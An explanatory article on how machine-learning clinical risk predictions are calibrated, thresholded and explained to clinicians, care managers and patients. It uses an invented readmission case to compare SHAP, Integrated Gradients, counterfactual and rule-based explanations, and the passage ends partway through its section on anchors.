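# Explaining machine-learning risk predictions to clinicians, care managers and patients: what makes an explanation actionable

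## What does a risk prediction say, and who has to act on it?

A clinical risk prediction is a model's estimate of the probability that a person will have a given outcome within a given time, such as a move to intensive care in the next day, a return to hospital within a month of going home, or a heart attack in the next ten years. Hospitals, health plans and patient apps use these estimates to help decide who needs attention. Many of them add an explanation, which is a simplified account of why the person's estimate is high or low. An explanation is actionable when it helps someone choose and carry out a step available to them. How much it helps depends partly on what the estimate means and who is reading the explanation.

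*Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes risk prediction from diagnosis by timing. Diagnosis usually concerns a disease the patient already has, while risk prediction concerns something that may happen later. It may therefore still be possible to change the outcome, but nobody can check the prediction at the bedside.

### How a model learns from past records

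Developers begin with the records of people whose outcome they already know. They choose the outcome and the time window, then collect what was on file about each person before that window began. Each item is called a feature. Examples are age, a blood pressure reading, a laboratory value and the number of admissions in the past year. An algorithm searches these records for the pattern of features that best fits who had the outcome and who did not, and the model applies that pattern to new patients.

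Logistic regression, the older and simpler method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Gradient-boosted trees, a common newer method, combine many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the trees before it. They can capture more complicated patterns, but no one can work out the result from a list of weights.

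*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer kind of model, which warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The team trained it on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals, using 97 features that include vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and the time of day. They divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and trained the algorithm to predict from the data at the start of each block whether the patient would deteriorate before it ended. The most important feature was the patient's highest breathing rate in the past day. The team then tested the model on nearly two million further admissions at 21 other hospitals.

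The developers rescaled eCARTv5's probabilities to a score from 0 to 100 for readability, but a newcomer can easily mistake the score for a percentage risk. In the larger of the two tests, patients deteriorated within a day after 14.2% of the readings at 97 or above.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that these models estimate risk from associations between features and outcomes, and do not recover a person's "true" individual risk. Models that perform about equally well overall can give the same person very different predictions. The models are also not designed to identify which features cause the outcome.

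### What a predicted risk of 30% means

Mrs. Hadley, an invented patient, will serve as the example from here on. She is about to go home from hospital, and a model, also invented, estimates her risk of an unplanned readmission within 30 days at 30%, compared with an average predicted risk of 12%. She differs from the average patient in two features, her three admissions in the past year and the lack of a booked follow-up visit.

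The figures are realistic. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a readmission score at the three hospitals of Duke University Health System in North Carolina, where 10–12% of adult patients had an unplanned readmission within 30 days.

If the model is reliable, then of every 100 patients with a prediction of 30%, about 30 will return to hospital and about 70 will not. Mrs. Hadley's risk is two and a half times the average, but she will probably stay out of hospital. Her outcome alone can't show whether the 30% was right, because checking it requires outcomes from a group of patients.

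Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk in such groups. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes it from discrimination, which is a model's ability to give higher risks to people who go on to have the outcome than to people who do not. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model could double everyone's predicted risk and keep the same AUC, because the order of the patients would not change. Mrs. Hadley's real risk would then be 15%, but her rank would be the same.

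Van Calster and colleagues give the example of two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A test on two million patients found almost identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. But the Framingham model overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 selected by QRISK2.

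Calibration can fail for ordinary reasons. A model may be developed at a university hospital whose patients are sicker than those at the regional hospital that later adopts it. Treatments and referral habits change over the years. A very flexible algorithm trained on too little data fits the noise in its records, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme in both directions.

In the usual sense, good calibration means that about 30% of all the patients given a prediction of 30% have the predicted outcome. Some of those patients may be frail and very old, others younger with failing kidneys. Good calibration therefore does not guarantee that 30% is right for patients like Mrs. Hadley, who have three recent admissions and no visit booked. Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every combination of features utopian.

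Users often get little help in judging any of this. Studies of machine-learning models still omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of heart-surgery models. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that most models also give a single figure with no range around it.

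### How a threshold turns a probability into an alert

Before a predicted probability can lead to action, someone has to choose a threshold. The software raises an alert or adds the patient to a list only if the probability is at or above that threshold.

Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, argue that the data alone cannot supply the right threshold, because it depends on what mistakes cost. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who needs it, and C the harm of acting on one who does not. For a patient with risk p, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. The two sides balance at

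threshold = C / (C + B).

Their example is surgery for suspected ovarian cancer. They set the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5 because 5% of women would have a serious complication. They estimate that 95% of missed cancers and 15% of detected ones would lead to death or severe illness, so the benefit of detection is 80. The risk threshold for operating is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%, which treats detecting one cancer as worth 16 unnecessary operations. The formula holds only if the model is well calibrated, and someone who weighed the harms and benefits differently would get a different threshold.

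By the same arithmetic, using a 30% threshold for Mrs. Hadley means accepting a little over two wasted interventions for each one that reaches a patient who would have returned. That threshold is probably far too strict for a ten-minute phone call, but it may be about right for weeks of home nursing.

Staff time often determines where the cutoff for "high risk" is set. Doctors and case managers at Duke estimated that they could do extra work for about a quarter of all discharges, so the hospitals set the cutoff at 21 out of 100, the score that marked off the top quarter. Between 22% and 25% of the patients above it were readmitted, roughly twice the overall rate. About three in four were not, though Gallagher and colleagues could count only readmissions to Duke hospitals.

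On a ward the threshold also determines how much warning the staff get. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, ran six scores over the records of 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. The table gives their results for two of the scores at a lower and a higher threshold. (Several members of the team also developed eCART.)

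| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 22 hours |
| eCART, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 31 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |

Raising the alert threshold on the Epic index, which comes with a widely used American records system, cuts alerts by about two-thirds. But it also leaves staff with an hour or less of warning before half of the deteriorations, which may be too little to prevent much.

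### Risk, explanation and recommended action

Once a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold, the system has to show someone the result. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists the common forms: pop-ups that interrupt work, scores on a dashboard, worklists, links to a set of medical orders, and messages to a team. Any of these can include a risk, an explanation and a recommended action, which readers easily confuse with one another.

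Mrs. Hadley's predicted risk of readmission within 30 days is 30%. An explanation might be that her three admissions in the past year and the lack of a booked follow-up visit raise this estimate. A recommended action might be to book a visit within seven days.

The risk, the explanation and the recommendation are claims about different things. The risk is a claim about how often patients with this prediction return, which a hospital can test by counting returns. The explanation is a claim about the model. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) defines explanations as simplified representations of how the values of the features affect the output. Such an explanation can be entirely faithful to the model without identifying anything worth doing. The recommendation is a claim about what would happen to Mrs. Hadley if somebody booked the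 visit. No one can undo her three admissions, but the missing visit is a modifiable factor, meaning a feature that someone could change. If her predicted risk fell after the booking, that would not prove that she had become any safer.

*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert at Stanford Hospital that kept these elements apart. The Epic index recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 measurements, and the system alerts staff when the score reaches 65. In a local check the AUC was only 0.70, so the designers hid the score to keep staff from assuming that a patient with an 80 was sicker than one with a 70. Staff instead saw the steps to take and a statement that a flagged patient had a one-in-five chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care in the next 6 to 18 hours.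 The published design includes no list of the measurements behind a particular patient's score. The checklist included a meeting where the doctor and nurse were to agree on the likely reason themselves.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) later compared patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with those who just reached it. Among patients at the threshold, the alert and the meeting together were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower rate of emergencies (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests). The estimate is imprecise (0.8 to 20.1 points), and deaths did not clearly differ. The study cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the meeting it prompted, and the protocol required no particular treatment. Still, it suggests that a risk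 score and an agreed routine can be useful even when staff have to work out the explanation themselves.

### Three readers, three decisions

The **ward clinician** has only minutes to consider a prediction. At Stanford, a team of physicians looks after 12 patients on average and up to 20, spread over several units, and reads the records largely on mobile devices. When an alert arrives, the clinician has to decide whether to go to the bedside now and what to check there. Mrs. Hadley's prediction is less urgent, but it reaches the clinician on a busy morning when someone else needs her bed. The clinician might want to know whether her three admissions had the same cause, whether that cause is under control today, and whether the record is right, since she may have a visit booked at a clinic whose calendar the hospital's software cannot access.

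A **care manager** is a nurse, social worker or other specialist who contacts high-risk patients and coordinates their care, often by telephone. Care managers have to decide whom to call, because their list has more patients than they can call in a working day. At Duke, where they are called case managers, the options for high-risk patients included a referral to more intensive support, a follow-up visit within seven days, a pharmacist's review of medicines and a phone call within 48 hours. Some high-risk patients do not need another person calling them. The protocol for a trial in Charlotte, *Aiming to Improve Readmissions Through InteGrated Hospital Transitions (AIRTIGHT)*, included patients whose score corresponded to a readmission rate above 20% but excluded those already under active care management for cancer or sickle cell disease.

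The care manager might ask whether anyone else is already looking after Mrs. Hadley, why nobody has booked her visit, and whether a call could fix that. Mrs. Hadley may lack transport or a regular doctor. The care manager would also want to know how much of the 30% risk is avoidable, which the model does not estimate. Gallagher and colleagues cite an estimate that about 27% of readmissions are preventable. If that held for patients like Mrs. Hadley, good care could prevent about eight of the 30 readmissions expected among every 100 patients.

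The **patient** usually has more time, and has to live with the choice. Guidelines supply a threshold for some decisions. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) mentions that a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10% sometimes guides prescribing. Wynants and colleagues argue that where there is room for discussion, patients do better with the risk itself than with a label such as "high", because they can then set their own threshold. Some people will take a tablet every day to avoid a 10% risk and others will not. Mrs. Hadley might first want to know whether 30% is a lot, and compared with whom. She might ask whether she is going home too early, what would bring her back, and which symptoms she should phone someone about. She already knows she has had three admissions in the past year, but she may not know that no appointment has been booked, and she could ask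 for one before she leaves.

Richwine, Everson and Nong estimate that 70% of American hospitals use AI to predict how inpatients will fare and 59% use it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Their estimates come from a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026).

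## When is an explanation actionable?

Mrs. Hadley's explanation lists two features: her three admissions in the past year and the missing follow-up visit. Whether it is actionable depends on the definition, and researchers define the word differently. Some look at how much a model reduces a doctor's uncertainty. Others look at whether anyone can change the features, or at what people do and think after reading the explanation.

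### Less uncertainty for the clinician

*Making machine learning matter to clinicians* (Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) calls a model actionable to the extent that it improves on clinicians' judgment alone. Doctors have to rank the possible causes of an illness and then choose a treatment whose effect is also uncertain. Too much uncertainty can delay a diagnosis or lead doctors to try several tests and treatments at once. A model that narrows the possibilities should help with both.

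The team measures this narrowing with entropy, a quantity from information theory. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If p is the probability of each possible diagnosis, then

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where Σ means adding up over all the diagnoses. A model's actionability is the clinicians' entropy minus the model's, averaged over a set of test patients.

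In an invented example, doctors treating an intensive care patient with a fever put the chance of infection at 40%, cancer at 30%, heart failure at 20% and a drug reaction at 10%. These probabilities have an entropy of 1.85 bits. A model puts infection at 85% and each of the others at 5%, which lowers the entropy to 0.85 bits. The model therefore scores 1 bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

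This calculation doesn't take the true diagnosis into account. A model that always gave infection a probability of 100% would score 1.85 bits, the maximum here, even if a drug had caused the fever. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring model may be "confidently wrong". They propose the measure only as an early filter, before developers check calibration and weigh benefits against harms.

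They apply the same idea to treatment, using the probabilities of what happens to the patient next. Suppose antibiotic A cures 60% of patients and antibiotic B cures 90%, and doctors choose each half the time. The overall cure rate is 75%, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. A model that always recommends B lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. But a model that always recommended a drug with a 5% cure rate would lower it further, to 0.29 bits, because entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, whether it is good or bad.

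The measure can also penalize a useful warning. If Mrs. Hadley's doctor had assumed her readmission risk was the average 12%, the model's 30% would raise the entropy from 0.53 to 0.88 bits. The prediction would get a negative score, even though it might lead somebody to book her visit. Ehrmann and colleagues concede that a model that screens for overlooked problems can be actionable even if it increases uncertainty.

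In a later paper, *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026) come closer to the everyday meaning of "actionable". They require a prediction to soon lead to a definable action that staff had not already considered or made a priority. Their example of a prediction that fails this test is an alert that a patient recovering from septic shock will probably need a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, staff already check vital signs every hour, and there is no clinical reason yet to step up breathing support or order more tests, so the team would have nothing new to do even if the model were nearly perfect.

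Both papers assess the prediction itself, whether or not it comes with an explanation. An explanation might make the breathing-tube alert useful if it showed the team something they had missed, such as a rising sedative dose.

### Features that someone can change

Computer scientists who study loans and hiring use a different test. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering changeable features. People can't change their age, they can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and their income can go up or down. Of Mrs. Hadley's two features, only the missing visit passes this test.

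An explanation can list features that a person can change and still be of no use. American lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons, and they often choose these with attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to the prediction. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) tested two such methods, SHAP and LIME, on three lending datasets, with up to four features in each explanation. For a logistic regression model on one dataset of 5,842 people, 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations contained no feature that could have reversed the refusal if changed on its own.

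No choice of features could have fixed all of these, because 22.2% of the refused applicants would have stayed refused whatever they changed, and another 36.8% needed to change two or more features at once. But many explanations missed a single change that would have worked. Restricting the list to changeable features lowered the SHAP figure only from 77.3% to 70.3%. In another dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 who could get a loan only by earning at least $581 less. An explanation that listed "monthly income" without a direction would have led that person to try to earn more.

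A particular person may also be unable to change something that people in general can. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, separate hard limits, the features a person cannot change, from soft ones, which reflect how difficult each remaining change would be for them. They suggest asking people about both before recommending anything. In their experiments, respecting the hard limits could make it considerably harder to find a recommendation that worked.

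The percentages from lending may not apply to medicine, where the goal is also different. A loan applicant wants the model's decision to change because approval is the goal, while Mrs. Hadley wants to stay out of hospital regardless of her risk score.

### What doctors and teachers say they would do

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose for a hospital patient whom other doctors were also treating. They looked at a mock-up of a patient record with non-working buttons and said what they would do with the information. The teachers did the same with a system for placing students in courses.

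The team catalogued 60 actions from the transcripts. Thirteen take place within the system, such as correcting an entry or requesting more information. Seventeen take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are changes in thinking, such as noticing an option, comparing the output with other knowledge or deciding whether to use the system at all.

The catalogue connects these actions to 12 categories of information. An attribution covers one, how the patient's data relate to the output, and a counterfactual explanation covers another, what different data would have changed the prediction. Participants most often mentioned a third category, trusted outside sources such as practice guidelines and research papers. They also wanted to know who had built the system and what colleagues had decided. One doctor asked for the cost of each medicine, to judge whether the patient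 could afford to keep taking it.

The researchers counted 2,190 changes of mind, compared with 200 actions in the system and 270 outside it. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the variables in the model, said, "I think I would trust the application more", and conceded that this was "not an active verb".

These figures count what people mentioned in an interview, which may differ from what they would do on a ward. Asking people to think aloud in front of a screen that does not respond also probably elicits more thoughts than actions. Mansi and colleagues call the study formative.

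### Does a change of belief count as an action?

If it does, most explanations that people find interesting will qualify as actionable, but if it does not, most of what the doctors and teachers described will not.

Decision theory gives a reason for leaving belief out. *The medium, the message and the measure*, a review of telehealth, defines the value of information as the expected benefit of what someone does because of it, minus the expected benefit of carrying on as before, so the value is zero if nobody acts differently. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a similar view of research into how AI models work, defining an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight.

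People can also find information helpful but seldom act on it. In *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, Bowden and Coiera (2017) reviewed 22 studies of shared records in emergency care. In a Scottish survey, more than 81% of clinicians rated the shared record as helpful or very helpful, but they reported that it changed how they managed the patient in only 20% of the cases where they opened it.

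An explanation can move a doctor's estimate of risk in the right direction but not far enough to change the decision. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, a review of AI for hormone disorders, gives the example of a lump in the thyroid gland. The decision to take a needle biopsy depends on whether a well-calibrated risk crosses the threshold for doing one. If the doctor's estimate stays on the same side of that threshold, the explanation changes nothing for the patient that day.

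By contrast, Mansi and colleagues argue that thoughts guide what people later do, and leaving them out hides much of what an explanation contributes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, grants that understanding a model may be a goal in itself. That is a fair reason to provide explanations, but it does not make them actionable.

The most workable answer is to count a change of belief only when it changes what the reader does, including deciding not to act. Suppose a care manager reads that Mrs. Hadley has no booked visit, remembers booking one at an outside clinic, concludes that the 30% risk estimate is too high, and calls another patient first. If she had only become more confident in the estimate and kept working down her list, the explanation would not have affected anyone's care, and her added confidence would be an improvement only if the model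 was reliable.

Such effects are easier to observe than beliefs. The trial protocol *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a plan to record how soon staff consult the critical care team or step up antibiotics, and which groups of patients benefit most from the actions that alerts prompt.

### Where "interpretability-impeding confounders" comes from

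The definitions so far describe what an explanation should achieve. Researchers at IBM coined the phrase "interpretability-impeding confounders" for some of the obstacles. In *Learning Patient Engagement in Care Management*, Das, Chen and colleagues (2019) present a model that predicts whether patients will respond to a care manager. They mention in passing efforts to make machine learning "actionable" for health professionals and patients, and write that researchers were running qualitative studies to identify these confounders and understand individual differences. They do not define the phrase, and they cite a 1994 statistics paper on missing data for it, probably by mistake.

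The likely origin is an earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Making Sense of Patient-Generated Health Data for Interpretable Patient-Centered Care* (Hsueh, Dey and colleagues, 2017). It lists "interpretability-impeding factors" that make it hard for patients to understand their own data: confounders, noisy or irrelevant measurements, and the unknown time lag between a trigger and its effect. The paper's citation for this list is a framework for self-experimentation by Karkar and colleagues. For example, a person with irritable bowel syndrome might keep a diary to find out which foods bring on symptoms. Both patients and their doctors struggle to interpret such diaries, according to *The Importance of Starting With Goals in N-of-1 Studies*.

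In the 2017 list, confounders are one obstacle among several, but in the IBM phrase two years later the word seems to stand for all of them. The word has a narrower meaning in statistics, where a confounder influences both a feature and the outcome, so the two move together even if neither causes the other. The IBM phrase is easier to understand as shorthand for anything in health data that stops people from using a model's output as a guide to action. "Individual differences" then covers the obstacles that lie with the readers, such as their role, experience and comfort with numbers. Neither paper measured how much any of these obstacles matters.

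### The steps from explanation to benefit

To do anyone any good, an explanation has to lead to an action that helps. The reader first has to understand the explanation, judge whether to believe it, see an option and be able to carry it out.

Bowden and Coiera use a similar sequence, the information value chain, which runs from the use of a system through information, decisions and care to the patient's outcome. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. *A Scalable Service to Improve Health Care Quality*, a proposal for a trial of performance feedback sent to health professionals, describes how some people never open the email and some who read it decide not to follow it up. Even small losses add up. If four out of five explanations succeeded at each of the five steps, only about a third would lead to a benefit.

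Mrs. Hadley's explanation could fail at any of them. Suppose the screen shows "Follow-up: none". The model has used the right information, but the label may mislead the care manager into thinking that Mrs. Hadley missed her earlier appointments. The care manager may then call to ask why she doesn't turn up.

Once the care manager understands the label, she still has to decide whether it is true and whether the 30% deserves attention. If an outside clinic has already booked the visit, she should discount the explanation. After many false alarms, she may also discount explanations that are right. The aim at this step is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes everyone believe the model more would help with the first but not the second.

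Next, she needs to see what she can do. If the screen had shown only the three admissions, she could have understood and believed the explanation but still not known how to act on it. The missing visit does suggest booking one. But if the ward clerk already books a visit for every patient before they leave, the explanation adds nothing and would not be actionable by Vinnakota and colleagues' test.

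An explanation that suggests an action is little help to someone who cannot take it. The clinic may have no appointments for three weeks, the care manager may not be allowed to book one, or Mrs. Hadley may have no transport. *Position* warns that explanations without control can frustrate users, and recommends working out in advance which actions are feasible and who has the authority to take them. The same explanation may therefore be actionable for a care manager who can arrange a taxi but not for a ward doctor who cannot.

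Finally, Mrs. Hadley may go to her appointment and still be back in hospital a week later. Patients without a booked visit may return more often because many of them have no regular doctor, and a single appointment might do little to change that. Her explanation covers only the model, so it can't establish whether a visit would lower her risk. To find out, the hospital would have to compare patients it offered a visit with similar patients it did not.

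## What does each kind of explanation tell a clinician?

Software can produce a list of features like Mrs. Hadley's by different methods, and what the list means depends on the method. Besides attributions and counterfactual explanations, software can give rule-based explanations, which show which conditions were enough to produce the prediction, and example-based explanations, which show earlier patients with similar records. Some models need no separate explanation because a reader can follow the calculation.

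### Models that a reader can check by hand

Doctors can work out a patient's ten-year risk under the Framingham model from a table of points. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (Bezerra, Viana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 70-year-old man with diabetes who does not smoke or take blood pressure medicine. He gets 14 points for his age, 4 for his total cholesterol, 3 for a systolic blood pressure of 170, 3 for diabetes and 2 for his low level of HDL, the "good" cholesterol. His total of 26 is well into the high-risk category, which starts at 15 points, and a second table converts it to a risk above 30%.

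A model like this is transparent because the doctor can redo the sum and look up what any other blood pressure would have scored. The points table is a simple additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

Even a points table can mislead, because the features with the most points do not always decide the category. Bezerra and colleagues wrote software that looks for a minimal set of facts sufficient to put a patient in his category. For this man it chose age, blood pressure and diabetes, and left out total cholesterol, which had given him more points than either of the last two. The three chosen features come to 20 points, and the best possible cholesterol results would take off only 2, so he would still be at high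 risk. (By the men's table, age and blood pressure would be enough on their own. The software probably kept diabetes because it also let the patient's sex vary.)

The deterioration model eCARTv5 is too complicated to be written as a points table. For such "black box" models, developers run a second program that probes the finished model and produces a post hoc explanation. The explanation is an approximation, so it can be wrong about how the model works even when the prediction is right.

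In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar argue against relying on transparent models alone, because black boxes have become standard for images and text and because a transparent model's reasoning can also be too complex to follow. They concede that black boxes are by no means always more accurate on other kinds of data.

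Each kind of post hoc explanation answers a narrow question that is easy to confuse with a more useful one:

| Kind | Question it answers | Question a clinician may take it to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How far did each feature move this prediction from a reference value? | What is making this patient ill? |
| Counterfactual | Which different values would have changed the prediction? | What should I change to make this patient safer? |
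| Rule-based | Which conditions are enough to keep the prediction as it is? | At what values does a patient become high-risk? |
| Example-based | Which earlier patients have the most similar data? | What will happen to this patient? |

### Attribution: dividing up a prediction

SHAP, the attribution method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

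Mrs. Hadley's gap is 18 percentage points, from 12% to 30%. To divide it, the software needs a prediction for every combination of known and unknown features:

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 12% |
| Past admissions only | 20% |
| Missing visit only | 16% |
| Both features | 30% |

If the software reveals the admissions first, they add 8 points, and the missing visit then adds 10. If it reveals the missing visit first, the visit adds 4 points, and the admissions then add 14. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages them. The admissions get (8 + 14) / 2 = 11 points and the missing visit gets (10 + 4) / 2 = 7, which add up to the full 18.

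With more features there are more orders to average. For n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

Here S is any set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the prediction when the model is given only those features. The sum runs over every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For Mrs. Hadley, this share is always 1/2.

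Lundberg and Lee show that only this division meets three conditions. The contributions must add up exactly to the prediction, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature must not lose credit when its effect in the model grows. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical because every added feature doubles the number of sets. eCARTv5's 97 features would form more than 10²⁸ sets, so software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

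Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so SHAP represents an "unknown" feature by averaging the predictions over values it might have had. To simplify the calculation, software often treats the features as independent, so it may combine values that rarely occur together in a real patient.

Because of this averaging, booking the missing visit may not lower the prediction by the 7 points attributed to it, from 30% to 23%, as a care manager might expect. Suppose one in five patients goes home without a booked visit, and the software treats the features as independent. The 20% for "past admissions only" is then an average of 30% for patients without a visit and 17.5% for patients with one (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 17.5 = 20). Booking the visit would therefore lower Mrs. Hadley's prediction by 12.5 points, though it would not necessarily lower her actual chance of returning.

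The 11 and the 7 also don't show how the two features interact. Alone, the first would add 8 points and the second 4. The other 6 points are added only when both features are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally. Imrie and colleagues describe this as a general limitation of attribution, since features often act in combination.

The numbers also depend on the comparison group. If the hospital compared Mrs. Hadley only with other patients who had three recent admissions, her admissions would get no points, although her prediction would still be 30%. The 11 and the 7 would also add up in the same way if 30% were a poor estimate.

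Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a baseline patient and moves all the features together, in small steps, toward the real patient's values. At each step it measures how steeply the prediction responds to each feature. The contribution of feature i is the distance it moved times its average slope along the way:

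IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where x is the patient, b the baseline, F the model and α the fraction of the distance covered. These contributions also add up to the difference between the two predictions, and the method needs only 20 to 300 runs of the model.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues imagine a model whose output is the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is 0 and 0, and the case to explain is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one at every step from the baseline to the case. The Shapley method gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. Two hospitals that use the same model but different explanation methods could therefore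 show different leading features for the same patient.

The baseline is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs, but patient records have no obvious equivalent. Brown and colleagues, who tested explanations of a deterioration model on clinicians, used the median of 100 randomly chosen patient records. After they rescaled the contributions, one patient's oxygen setting at a particular hour scored 4.5, meaning that its contribution was 4.5 standard deviations above the average. A clinician can't convert that score into points of risk.

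### Counterfactuals: a similar patient with a different prediction

A counterfactual method looks for an imaginary patient who closely resembles the real one but gets a different prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets this up as a search for the altered data x′ that minimize

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part measures how far the model's prediction f(x′) is from the target y′. The second measures how far the altered data x′ is from the real data x. The program raises the weight λ until the prediction is close enough to the target.

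Whoever builds a counterfactual explanation has to decide how to measure distance when one feature is in years and another in millimetres of mercury. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this a key challenge, because there is no meaningful way to map such scales onto each other.

The choice of distance measure can completely change the answer. The 2017 paper explains a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a college grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48, and the program searched for changes that would lower the predicted grade to the average. With a simple distance measure, it returned an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. When the researchers divided each change by how much that feature usually varies, the program kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the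 exam score to 32.4.

The same paper gives a medical example, a neural network that scores the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from 0 to 1. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level in a two-hour test had been 154.3. She can't change her insulin to that level while keeping everything else the same, and the paper acknowledges that the method treats the features as independent. It suggests that people could use the results to check for errors in their data. A doctor would be using the explanation well if it led them to suspect a laboratory error in her insulin result.

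The man with 26 Framingham points shows how much lowering a risk score can differ from good care. His age and diabetes account for 17 points, and he needs 14 or fewer to leave the high-risk category. He can get there with near-ideal total cholesterol, HDL and blood pressure, but only if his blood pressure falls without medicine. A blood pressure below 120 scores −2 if untreated but 0 if treated, so with medicine he would still have at least 15 points. A doctor who took the counterfactual as a treatment plan would have a reason not to prescribe blood pressure medicine.

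For hospital patients, Brown and colleagues used CoMTE, a method that replaces a patient's measurements with whole series copied from other patients' records. It changes as few features as possible to bring the predicted risk below the cutoff for the top 5%. One patient would have fallen below that cutoff with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplemental oxygen. Treating the last change as an instruction would be dangerous, because turning down the oxygen does not improve the health of a patient who needs it.

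A prediction usually has more than one counterfactual. If the cutoff for Mrs. Hadley's list were 20%, a booked visit would take her off it under the assumption above, and so could fewer past admissions. Both describe the model correctly, but the care manager can act only on the visit. Imrie and colleagues also warn that changing a feature may still change the prediction even if a counterfactual leaves that feature out. Showing several counterfactuals helps with both problems. But almost all methods return one set of exact values, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of counterfactuals that give ranges instead.

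### Rules: what is enough to keep the prediction

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a widely used method for finding rules. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the prediction almost never changes, even if the patient's other features do. For Mrs. Hadley, it might be "three or more admissions in the past year and no booked visit". The model would then almost always put her in the high-risk group, whatever her age or blood results.

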